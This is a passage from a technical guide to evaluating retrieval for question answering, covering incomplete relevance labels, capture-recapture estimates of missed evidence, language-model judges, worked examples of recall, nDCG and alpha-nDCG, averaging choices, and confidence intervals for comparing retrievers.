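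### Scores that skip unjudged documents

Another response is to leave unjudged documents out of the calculation. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a score called bpref, short for binary preference, which depends only on whether a system ranks documents judged relevant above documents judged irrelevant. For a question with *R* documents labelled relevant:

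bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*/*R*)

The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved. For each one, *n* is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, capped at *R*.

Suppose a question has four relevant documents, and a system returns seven documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged, unjudged, relevant. The first relevant document scores 1, and the other two score 0.75 each because one judged irrelevant document ranks above them. The fourth relevant document was not retrieved and scores 0, so bpref is 2.5/4, or 0.625. If the unjudged documents counted as irrelevant, the three retrieved relevant documents would score 1, 0.5 and 0, and bpref would fall to 0.375.

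Buckley and Voorhees tested a slightly adjusted version of bpref by deleting TREC's labels at random and checking whether the ranking of systems changed. With a quarter of the labels left on one collection, and half on the noisiest, bpref still ranked systems almost as it had with all of them. The rankings from the standard measures changed after fewer deletions. However, labels from a pool of title-word searches are a skewed sample, unlike the fair sample left by random deletion. Buckley and Voorhees raise this problem, noting that a good but novel system may retrieve irrelevant documents that no pooled system returned, and bpref would not penalise it for them.

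Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call pooling inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. As an alternative to bpref, they automatically build an unbiased set of labels from the biased one.

bpref also needs documents that someone has judged irrelevant, and many question-answering benchmarks have none. Nobody read the hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which reused the benchmark's questions, left those documents out of its corpus because it could not verify that they contributed nothing to the answers. CMASS is better placed, since its judges read and rejected more than 14,000 pairs.

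### Estimating how many were missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture works for documents too. Suppose one retriever finds 40 relevant documents and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first retriever found 20 of the second one's 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all relevant documents, its 40 imply a total of 60:

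40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the retrievers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different documents, so both missed about 10 of the estimated 60. Recall is 80% for the first retriever and 60% for the second when measured against the 50 documents found, but 67% and 50% when measured against the estimated total.

The estimate assumes that the second retriever is no more likely to find a document the first one found than any other document. This is rarely true, because both retrievers find the documents that share the question's words or state the fact plainly and miss the less obvious ones. The overlap is therefore larger, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

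Suppose the corpus holds 120 relevant documents, and 60 of them use wording that neither retriever can match. If the retrievers independently find two-thirds and half of the other 60, they return 40 and 30 documents with 20 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, half the true number. An evaluator should therefore choose retrievers that work as differently as possible, such as BM25 and an embedding model, and treat the result as a minimum. If the two specialise so strongly that a document found by one is less likely to be found by the other, the estimate will be too high instead.

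The pooled additions in CMASS allow a rough calculation on real data. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 846 of them, Gemma 4 31B retrieved 1,428 and Qwen 3.5 9B retrieved 1,742. Sol and Gemma shared 171, which gives an estimated total of about 7,100. The other two pairs give about 8,000 and 10,800. The agents found 3,456, so about 3,600 to 7,300 more documents of this kind may be missing from a benchmark with 40,736 labels. The estimate covers only documents that match the phrase rules and that BM25 agents can reach, so the real number is probably higher.

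### A corpus 97 times larger

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how unjudged documents can distort recall. They added a ten-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and repeated their retrieval tests. The corpus grew from 100,195 documents to 9,771,311, which is about 97 times larger, although they describe it as roughly ten times larger. They removed repeated web addresses but judged none of the new documents, so every one counted as irrelevant.

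| Retriever | Recall at 5, original | Recall at 5, enlarged | Recall at 1,000, original | Recall at 1,000, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 11.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 73.9% | 56.3% |

BM25 weights words by how rare they are in the corpus. Chen and colleagues think it improved because the larger collection gave it better estimates of that rarity. The original corpus holds dozens of pages gathered for each question, which presumably made some of the questions' most informative words seem more common than they are on the web.

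An embedding model scores each document using only the question and that document, so new documents can push evidence further down the list but cannot change the order of the old ones. The fall in recall is real if the new documents ranked above the evidence are useless, but it is an artefact of the labels if they also support the answer. Some of the fall could well be an artefact, because a copy of an evidence page at a different web address would count as irrelevant.

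Answer accuracy can serve as a check because it does not depend on the labels. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% on the enlarged corpus, and the accuracy of Search-R1, a model trained to search, fell from 10.36% to 8.33%. These agents searched only once or twice per question and saw five results each time, so recall at 5 is the relevant comparison. Recall at 5 fell by a fifth, while accuracy fell by almost a third for Qwen3-32B and a fifth for Search-R1. If the new documents had contained much of the evidence, accuracy should have fallen by less than recall.

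Most of the fall near the top of the list therefore looks real, though the evidence is thin. The drops in accuracy are 27 and 17 questions out of 830. No comparable check exists for the 12.5-point fall in recall at 1,000, and an artefact could explain more of it. Judging the relevance of a sample of the new documents that displaced evidence would settle the question with fairly little work.

Buckley and Voorhees suggest bpref for a judged collection that sits inside a larger unjudged one. But an embedding model keeps the judged documents in the same order when the unjudged ones are added, so bpref over the full ranking would not change even though the generator would receive worse results.

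### Auditing the labels

An evaluator can also read the top results that have no label. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *MATRI* for a maternal-health chatbot in India. A language model had labelled the evidence for 100 generated questions, finding an average of 6.5 answer-bearing passages per question. The team then examined the unlabelled passages in the top ten results of its strongest retriever. Of these, 5.0% contained part of the answer, 65.5% were on the topic but insufficient, and 29.5% were irrelevant.

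Jha and colleagues conclude that their labels cover more than 95% of the evidence. This is true only if the top ten results include all the unlabelled evidence. Their best retriever found 48% of the labelled passages in its top ten, which leaves about seven unlabelled results per question. If 5% of those are evidence, the labels miss about a third of a passage per question within the top ten. If the retriever also finds only 48% of the unlabelled evidence, the labels miss about 0.7 passages per question in total and cover about 90% of the evidence. The true coverage may be lower, since passages the labelling missed are probably harder to find.

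*MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for retrieving expert-level text and images, also reports low rates of relevant documents wrongly labelled irrelevant. Human auditors checked 120 top results for each of two types of task and found rates of 2.5% and 3.3%. The second figure is based on four documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

Other corpora do much worse. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested RECOR, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, with four retrievers on 858 turns. When the top five results contained no labelled document, which the labels would count as a complete failure, they had a language model check whether those results held the answer anyway. The results did in 28% of such cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest.

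One question is why glucose meters react to glucose and not to other sugars. A retrieved document explains that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose, but the labels mark the document as irrelevant. In 41% of such cases for the second-strongest retriever, the answer came from a document the benchmark had collected as a hard negative for the same question. The hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus may have the same weakness, although its questions are much more obscure.

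Kochergin and Konovalov also found evidence that does not depend on a judge. For the second-strongest retriever, 16.4% of the apparent failures contained a near-verbatim copy of a labelled document under another identifier. A small model also answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when given the disputed results, compared with 1% when given no documents.

Counting unlabelled answers changes a comparison of retrievers less than you might expect from those rates, because strong retrievers have fewer apparent failures. According to the labels, the four retrievers found a relevant document in their top five for 28%, 65%, 77% and 82% of turns. Including the unlabelled answers raises these figures to roughly 48%, 81%, 93% and 95%. The order stays the same, but most of the gap between the two best retrievers disappears.

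### Language models as judges

Many documents stay unjudged because relevance judging is slow. Models judged 48,991 pairs for CMASS, which would take a person about 1,600 hours at two minutes a pair. Kochergin and Konovalov cite 2024 work by Thomas and by Upadhyay in favour of filling gaps in the labels with model judgments, and a 2025 warning from Clarke and Dietz that the practice is circular. If a language model writes the labels and a similar model reranks the results, the reranker can score higher by making the same mistakes as the judge. On the Giles question from the first section, both might accept a passage about a different Billy Giles, which would raise the score.

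Agreement between judges depends heavily on how many categories they use. Kochergin and Konovalov had two open models, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, judge whether each list of five documents supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 250 of the lists without seeing the labels or knowing which retriever had produced each list. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

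| Judges compared | Identical label, three categories | Kappa, three categories | Kappa, "partly" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 and Qwen3-14B | 70% | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| phi-4 and the audit | 64% | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B and the audit | 68% | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The last column looks good partly because it omits the difficult cases. Many of these cases come from questions with evidence in several documents, since a single document often supports only part of the answer. CMASS avoids the vague middle category by asking a judge about each required fact separately. Its second judge seldom disagreed with the first, but both are Claude models, so any errors they share would not show up as disagreements.

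The results also depend on which model is the judge. As a control, Kochergin and Konovalov gave the judges documents retrieved for a different conversation in the same field. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 lists and phi-4 accepted 4.1%, but SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, accepted 30.7%. They also compared phi-4 with human annotators on another benchmark, MTRAG. It accepted 8% of the passages the annotators had rejected, but only 59% of those they had marked relevant. Part of the shortfall is probably because phi-4 was instructed to check whether a passage supported the core of the answer, which is a stricter test than relevance.

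With every judge, missing labels accounted for a larger share of apparent failures when the retriever was stronger, but the size of that share varied widely between judges. For the best retriever, phi-4 classified 10% of apparent failures as genuine, Qwen3-14B 21% and a panel of four small models 2%, leaving out the partial cases. Model-made labels are therefore safer for comparing retrievers than for stating how much evidence a retriever finds.

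Even that use requires keeping the judge separate from the systems under test, which is easy to get wrong. The three agents evaluated on CMASS come from different model families than its relevance judges. But Kochergin and Konovalov used a Claude model as their auditor, and a Claude model also wrote the search queries for their two strongest retrievers. Their count of near-verbatim copies avoids this problem because it involves no judge.

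People should also check a sample of the documents that the model accepted. Jha and colleagues' audit covered only unlabelled passages, so it could not reveal any that the model had wrongly labelled as evidence. On *MRMR*'s theorem tasks, three of the 120 audited documents had been wrongly accepted. Each one counts as relevant when recall is calculated, which lowers the score of every retriever that correctly leaves it out.

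## Computing the retrieval scores

Once the labels exist, a score can be calculated from a ranked list with simple arithmetic. Different scores can rate the same list very differently because some count documents, some count facts, and some also give more credit to results near the top.

Suppose a question about a supplier contract has four required facts: the price (A), the start date (B), the notice period (C) and the governing law (D). The retriever returns five documents.

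| Rank | Required facts in the document |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A |
| 3 | B and C |
| 4 | None |
| 5 | D |

The retriever found four of the question's six evidence documents. It missed one containing A and one containing D.

### Scores that count documents

recall at *k* = evidence documents in the first *k* results / all evidence documents

precision at *k* = evidence documents in the first *k* results / *k*

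For the contract question, recall at 5 is 4/6, or 67%, and precision at 5 is 4/5, or 80%. The highest possible precision depends on how many evidence documents exist for the question. If there are only two, precision at 10 can't exceed 20%.

*CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text and images, counts the first *k* unique items, so a retriever gains nothing by returning the same item twice. Evaluators who label documents but retrieve passages should apply this rule carefully. If the top five passages come from one contract, an evaluator counting unique documents would continue down the list to find five different ones, but a generator with room for five passages would receive text from only that contract.

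Two simpler scores suit questions that a single document can answer. Hit at *k* is 1 if the first *k* results include any evidence document and 0 otherwise. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first evidence document, and its average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The contract ranking scores 1 on both because its first document is evidence, even though that document contains only the price.

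Complete recall is much stricter:

complete recall at *k* = 1 if the first *k* results include every evidence document, otherwise 0

Complete recall, averaged over questions, is the share of questions for which the retriever found all the evidence documents. It can reverse a comparison based on ordinary recall. *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers on MuSiQue's chains of linked facts. HippoRAG 2 had higher recall at 10 than the QueryFlow system (64.4% against 61.6%) but lower complete recall (31.1% against 37.8%). To see how this can happen, suppose there are two questions with two evidence documents each. A retriever that finds one document for each question has 50% recall and 0% complete recall. A retriever that finds both documents for one question and neither for the other has 50% recall and 50% complete recall.

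Complete recall for the contract question is 0, even though the five results contain all four facts. The two missing documents only repeat A and D. Complete recall therefore works when the labels list one document per fact, but it scores retrieval far too low when many documents state the same fact.

### Scores that count facts

Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, studied searches whose results should cover many subtopics of a query. In such a search, the value of a document depends on which other documents the retriever returns. Fact coverage, which the literature calls subtopic recall, follows from this idea:

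fact coverage at *k* = required facts supported by at least one of the first *k* results / all required facts

The first result in the contract ranking covers one of the four facts, and the second adds none because it repeats the price. The ranking covers three facts after the third result and all four after the fifth, so fact coverage at 5 is 4/4.

The evaluator has to decide when a document supports a fact. For QAMPARI's list questions, Amouyal and colleagues use two tests. The loose test is whether the answer's name, or a known alias, appears anywhere in the retrieved passages. The strict test counts only passages that annotators labelled as evidence. If the notice period is 30 days, the loose test would accept a document that says invoices are due in 30 days, and the strict test would reject an unlabelled document that states the notice period correctly.

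Min, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval*, proposed a pass-or-fail version called MRecall. Their example question is "What was Eli Whitney's job?", which has three answers: inventor, farm labourer and school teacher. For a question with *n* answers:

MRecall at *k* = 1 if the first *k* results contain at least min(*n*, *k*) of the answers, otherwise 0

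The cap at *k* exists because some questions have more than 100 answers, and Min and colleagues thought a retriever limited to a few passages deserved credit for covering a reasonable number. Treating the four contract facts as answers gives these results:

- At *k* = 1, the list needs one fact and has one, so MRecall is 1.
- At *k* = 2, it needs two and has one, so MRecall is 0.
- At *k* = 3, it needs three and has A, B and C, so MRecall is 1.
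- At *k* = 4, it needs four and has three, so MRecall is 0.
- At *k* = 5, it needs four and has all four, so MRecall is 1.

The score can fall as the list gets longer because the number of answers required rises with *k* until it reaches *n*. For example, Min and colleagues' system scored 56.7% at *k* = 5 and 55.1% at *k* = 10 on the questions with several answers in one development set. At *k* = 3, the contract ranking passes although fact coverage is 3/4 and the governing law is missing. Once *k* is at least *n*, a ranking passes only if the results contain every answer.

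### Scores that also depend on rank

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives each result a gain for its relevance and reduces that gain further down the list. If *g* is the relevance grade of the result at rank *i*:

DCG at *k* = Σ (2^*g* − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1), summed over the first *k* results

nDCG at *k* = DCG at *k* / DCG at *k* of the best possible ranking

With yes-or-no relevance, *g* is 1 or 0, and so is the gain. The discount is 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3, 0.431 at rank 4 and 0.387 at rank 5. The contract ranking has evidence at every rank except the fourth:

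DCG = 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.387 = 2.518

Six evidence documents exist, so the best possible ranking has evidence at all five ranks:

best DCG = 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 + 0.387 = 2.948

nDCG at 5 is 2.518/2.948, or 0.85. The best ranking has to include evidence that the retriever missed, and *PAR²-RAG* (2026) defines it this way, by sorting all the relevant documents. An evaluator who sorted only the four retrieved ones would get a best DCG of 2.562 and an nDCG of 0.98, which hides most of the failure.

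Some evaluations use finer grades. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) grades passages 0, 1 or 2, so the formula gives gains of 0, 1 and 3. If the document containing both B and C had grade 2 and the other evidence documents had grade 1, nDCG would fall to 0.71, because the highest-graded document is third in the list.

Ordinary nDCG gives a document that repeats a fact the same gain as one with new information. In *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008) proposed alpha-nDCG, which reduces the gain for repeated facts. They let α be the probability that a document labelled as containing a fact really contains it. If *r* higher-ranked documents have the same label, the chance that the reader still lacks the fact is (1 − α)^*r*, so each required fact in a document adds that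 amount to the document's gain. With α = 0.5, a fact adds 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the second and 0.25 the third.

| Rank | Facts | Discount | Gain, yes-or-no relevance | Discounted gain | Gain, α = 0.5 | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A again | 0.631 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 3 | B and C | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 2 | 1.000 |
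| 4 | None | 0.431 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | D | 0.387 | 1 | 0.387 | 1 | 0.387 |
| Total | | | | 2.518 | | 2.702 |

The best ranking for alpha-nDCG starts with the document containing B and C, for a gain of 2. Next come a document with A and one with D, for a gain of 1 each, and then a second copy of each, for 0.5 each:

best alpha-DCG = 2 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.215 + 0.193 = 3.540

Alpha-nDCG at 5 is 2.702/3.540, or 0.76. Finding the best order is easy here but appears to be computationally hard in general, so scoring software usually builds the order one document at a time, adding the one with the largest gain at each step.

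Clarke and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)", using six questions about the company as the facts. Three of the top ten documents together answer five of the questions, and none of the ten answers the sixth. One of those three answers only one question, which no other document answers. Counting answered questions would tie that document with several others, while a score that gives more credit for new information ranks it third. Clarke and colleagues also tested a common technique that adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. This technique generally improves traditional scores, but it lowered theirs.

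### Why the scores disagree

| *k* | Recall | Precision | Fact coverage | MRecall | nDCG | Alpha-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4/6 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

After two results, nDCG and precision are perfect because both documents are relevant, but fact coverage is 1/4 because the generator has only the price. After five results, fact coverage is perfect because the results include every fact, but recall is 4/6 because two labelled documents are missing. Alpha-nDCG is still below 1 because the second document repeats the price and the document with two facts is third.

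The same disagreement appears with real retrievers. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested 15 combinations of retrievers and rerankers on 55 questions from TREC's 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track. Adding a reranker to one strong retriever raised nDCG at 20 from 0.49 to 0.61, but fact coverage at 20 fell from 91.9% to 90.3%. The drop in coverage could be chance, but the large gain in nDCG did not bring more facts into the first 20 results. The two scores also use different labels, since human assessors judged relevance while a language model matched documents to facts.

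### When rank order matters to a generator

The discount in nDCG models a person who reads the results from the top and may stop at any point, but a generator receives all *k* passages in one prompt. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* that this difference makes scores built for human readers a poor fit for generators.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured the effect of a passage's position directly. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones that were unlikely to mislead it, and moved the relevant passage through the five positions. The table adds the nDCG of each arrangement, assuming the corpus contains no other relevant passage.

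| Position of the relevant passage | Accuracy | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 79.9% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 82.7% | 0.39 |

The arrangement with the lowest nDCG produced the most correct answers, probably because the last passage was closest to the question in the prompt. This result is evidence against the claim in *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* that moving the correct passage from rank 5 to rank 1 greatly improves the generator's output.

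Cuconasu and colleagues then used passages from real retrievers and arranged the top five in several ways, including the retriever's order, the reverse and a random shuffle. No arrangement gave significantly different accuracy from the shuffle for any of the four models. With the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. The tests used short lists, models from 2024 and questions about single facts, so the result may not hold for prompts with a hundred passages or questions that require a long chain of facts.

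For a generator that reads five or ten passages, I'd use a score that ignores order, such as fact coverage. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) also favors scoring the passages as a set, because a retriever can put many acceptable passages in the right order and still miss the decisive one.

Order matters when the number of passages isn't fixed. A developer may cut the list from 20 to 5 to save money, a length limit may drop the last few passages, or an agent may open only the top results. Reporting fact coverage or complete recall at several values of *k* shows these effects without discounting lower ranks. For example, Huang and colleagues found that QueryFlow's complete recall at 5, averaged over four datasets, was 62.6%, slightly above the 62.0% that a competing system, GFM-RAG, reached at 10. QueryFlow could therefore give a generator half as many documents with about the same chance of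 including all the evidence.

Besides handling rank order badly, these formulas all treat every irrelevant passage alike. Trappolini and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one relevant passage with four irrelevant ones. Its accuracy was 90.3% when the irrelevant passages were harmless and 83.5% when they were misleading, although every traditional score would be the same in both cases.

They propose a score called UDCG that takes this into account. It starts by showing the generator each passage alone and recording the probability that it answers instead of abstaining. This probability is the passage's utility, *u*, with a minus sign if the passage is irrelevant. The simple version of the score ignores position:

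UDCG = σ( (sum of positive *u* + γ × sum of negative *u*) / *k* )

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ is usually 1/3. A relevant passage with *u* = 0.9 and four harmless ones at −0.1 give a score of 0.54. Replacing the harmless passages with misleading ones at −0.9 lowers the score to 0.49. However, UDCG requires running the generator on every passage, and the scores apply only to that generator. A later section covers whether UDCG predicts correct answers better than simpler scores.

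### Which score fits which question

| Question type | Main score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one document | Hit at *k* | One copy of the evidence is enough, so recall would penalise the retriever for missing duplicates. |
| Chain of linked facts | Share of questions with every fact covered | Average fact coverage gives 75% to a four-step chain with a missing link, although the system has to guess that link. |
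| List | Fact coverage, with each item as a fact | A list with 12 of 13 items is still useful, but a pass-or-fail score would give it nothing. |
| Count or total | Share of questions with every fact covered | One missing item makes the number wrong. The facts should include any needed to rule candidates out. |
| Report | Fact coverage, plus alpha-nDCG if space is tight | Ordinary nDCG can be high when every document covers the same aspect. |

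The share of questions with every fact covered is a fact-based version of complete recall, and it is a better choice than complete recall whenever several documents state the same fact. The contract ranking covers every fact at *k* = 5.

MRecall suits list questions with more answers than the top *k* results can hold, since no retriever could cover them all. It works poorly for questions that need a chain of facts when *k* is smaller than the number of facts, because a ranking can then pass while missing a needed fact. Precision is also worth reporting alongside any of these scores if irrelevant passages easily mislead the generator or if long prompts cost too much.

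### Fair comparisons

Retrievers should be compared on the same amount of retrieved text, and equal *k* doesn't guarantee that. Min and colleagues split Wikipedia into passages of up to 288 word fragments. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used passages averaging 100 words, or roughly 130 fragments. Both papers report MRecall at 10 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, but ten full-length passages from Min and colleagues hold about twice as much text as ten from *Beyond Single Embeddings*.

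An evaluator can compare retrievers with different passage lengths by fixing a token budget, such as 2,000 tokens including titles and separators. For each retriever, the evaluator goes down the ranking, adds passages until the next one would not fit, and computes fact coverage over the passages included. A system with 100-token passages gets about 20 of them, and one with 400-token passages gets about five. Fact coverage suits this comparison because the required facts stay the same when the passage length changes, unlike the number of relevant passages.

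Samuel and colleagues limited each of their report-writing pipelines to 50 documents. One pipeline took the top 50 results for a single query, and another took the top five results for each of ten queries. Because the pipelines searched the same collection, 50 documents gave each a similar amount of text.

Every retriever also has to search the same corpus with the same queries. If one system rewrites the question before searching and another doesn't, the difference in their scores reflects both the rewriting and the retrieval. To separate the two, the evaluator can save the rewritten queries and run them through both retrievers. Samuel and colleagues counted query writing as part of the generator for this reason.

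### Averaging over questions or documents

An evaluator can combine recall across questions in two ways. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the questions' recall scores, which gives every question equal weight. Micro-averaging divides the total number of evidence documents found by the total number that exist, which gives every document equal weight. The results can differ widely. Suppose one question has two evidence documents and the retriever finds both, while another has 98 and the retriever finds ten. The macro-average is (100% + 10.2%)/2, or 55.1%, and the micro-average is 12/100, or 12%.

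The gap between the two ways of computing recall is smaller in *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), but it still matters for anyone reproducing the numbers. The researchers gave research agents the topics of 72 published surveys on language models and checked how many of the papers cited by each survey the agents found. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 20.92% over all the papers together and 22.14% averaged over surveys. The seven agents ranked in the same order either way.

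The published table uses recall averaged over papers but precision averaged over surveys. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With these averages, o3's F1 is 24.4%. It would be 25.2% if recall were also averaged over surveys.

For question answering, averaging over questions is usually the better default, since users ask questions one at a time and a single question with hundreds of labelled documents shouldn't dominate the score. The choice matters most when questions vary widely in how much evidence they have, because recall tends to fall as the number of evidence documents grows (the next section explains why). With either method, the evaluator must leave out questions with no labelled evidence, because their recall is 0/0.

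Averaging results across several datasets again requires choosing what to weight equally. QueryFlow's lead over GFM-RAG in complete recall at 10 was 8.40 points when Huang and colleagues weighted their four datasets equally, and 7.57 points when they weighted all 4,596 questions equally.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the questions users might ask, and another sample would give a different score. For a pass-or-fail score such as complete recall, with a true rate *p* and *n* questions, the standard error is:

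standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At *p* = 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/80), or 5.6 points, for the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS, and √(0.25/830), or 1.7 points, for all 830. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true rate between 39% and 61% on the small set, and between about 47% and 53% on the large one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

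Ordinary recall and fact coverage can take values between 0 and 1, so their standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question scores divided by √*n*. This is usually smaller than the standard error of a pass-or-fail score.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The 858 conversation turns that Kochergin and Konovalov tested are not independent, because turns from the same conversation share a topic and often the same evidence. The number of conversations is therefore closer to the effective sample size.

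Search agents add another source of variation because the same agent can search differently each time. Zhang and colleagues reran every agent three times, and o3's recall averaged 17.76% with a standard deviation of 3.01 points. The 20.92% in their main table is about one standard deviation above that average. A fixed retriever with fixed queries avoids this variation because it normally returns the same list every time.

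### Comparing two retrievers on the same questions

Two retrievers tested on the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. Comparing them question by question removes this shared difficulty, so it can detect smaller differences than comparing two separate averages. The paired bootstrap is a simple way to do this:

1. Score both retrievers on every question and subtract one score from the other, which gives *n* differences.
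2. Draw *n* questions at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the drawn questions.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times and sort the averages. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

If the bootstrap interval for the difference between two retrievers excludes zero, chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. The evaluator should draw whole questions rather than individual documents, because one badly worded query can lose all of a question's evidence. When questions come in groups, such as turns of a conversation, the evaluator should draw whole groups. For recall averaged over documents, each repetition has to recompute both retrievers' totals from the drawn questions.

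Huang and colleagues' results show how much pairing helps. On the 4,596 questions, QueryFlow found complete evidence for 434 that GFM-RAG missed, and GFM-RAG did so for 86 that QueryFlow missed. The difference is (434 − 86)/4,596, or 7.57 points. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error of a paired difference has a short formula, which the bootstrap closely matches in large samples:

standard error = √( (434 + 86)/4,596 − 0.0757² ) / √4,596 = 0.48 points

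Treating the two systems as tested on separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 0.98 points, about twice as large. The gain is clear either way with this many questions. With only 80 questions and the same pattern of wins and losses, the standard error would be 3.7 points with pairing and 7.4 without. The 7.57-point gain would just pass the usual significance threshold in a paired test and fall far short of it in an unpaired one.

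A difference that looks large can also be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compared how well human annotators and the model Kimi K3 grouped the same papers on ten surveys. The humans led by 5.6 points on one measure of agreement with the experts' grouping, but the bootstrap interval ran from −1.8 to 12.8. With only ten surveys, that interval is rough and probably somewhat too narrow.

When many retrievers are compared, some are likely to look better than others by chance. The 15 combinations that Samuel and colleagues tested form 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, the 95% interval for the difference in scores would still exclude zero for about five pairs. An evaluator with that many candidates should choose the most promising ones on one set of questions and compare them again on another.

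## Questions whose evidence is spread over many documents

A retriever can be good at finding single documents and still rarely collect everything a question needs. Suppose it finds each of *m* evidence documents with probability *r*, and finding one does not change its chance of finding another. Then:

probability of finding all *m* documents = *r*^*m*

| Chance of finding each document | 2 documents | 4 documents | 10 documents |
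|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

If a retriever with 80% recall finds each document independently, it returns complete evidence for 41% of questions that need four documents and 11% of those that need ten. To return all ten documents for 90% of questions, it needs a recall of about 99%.

### When documents are not independent

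Real retrievers often return complete evidence for more questions than the formula predicts, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a retriever finds every document for half the questions and has a 60% chance of finding each document for the other half. Its recall is still 80%, but it returns complete evidence for 56% of four-document questions instead of the predicted 41%, because its misses are concentrated in the same questions.

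This effect is large on QAMPARI, the set of list questions from the first section. In *RVR*, Qian, Chen and Choi (2026) ran an embedding model tuned for these questions on the 1,000 test questions. They counted an answer as found if its text appeared in the top 100 passages. On average, the model found 66% of a question's answers. It passed MRecall at 100 on 29% of questions, where passing requires finding every answer unless there are more than 100. If the model had a 66% chance of finding each answer independently, it would pass 8% of questions with six answers and 0.3% of questions with 14, which is about the average number.

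Differences in difficulty between documents, by contrast, lower the chance of finding the whole chain at a given average recall. If a retriever independently finds two links with probability 0.95 and the third with probability 0.5, its average recall is 0.8, but it finds all three only 45% of the time, compared with 51% if all three were equally easy to find. Limited space has a similar effect, since each evidence document in the top five leaves one fewer place for the others.

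The formula also can't be used for questions that need several documents if *r* comes from simpler questions. *VL-DocIR* (Ott, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval over 388,548 page images from Wikipedia, scientific papers and company filings. One of its best configurations put the evidence page in the top five for 93.4% of questions with one piece of evidence on one page. Questions that draw on different documents have about two pieces of evidence each, so the formula would predict that retrieval finds all the evidence for about 87% of them. The measured figure was 27.6%.

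| Where the evidence is | All evidence pages in the top five |
|---|---|
| One page, one piece of evidence | 93.4% |
| One page, several pieces | 94.4% |
| Adjacent pages of one document | 71.4% |
| Nearby pages of one document | 69.0% |
| Distant pages of one document | 66.3% |
| Different documents | 27.6% |

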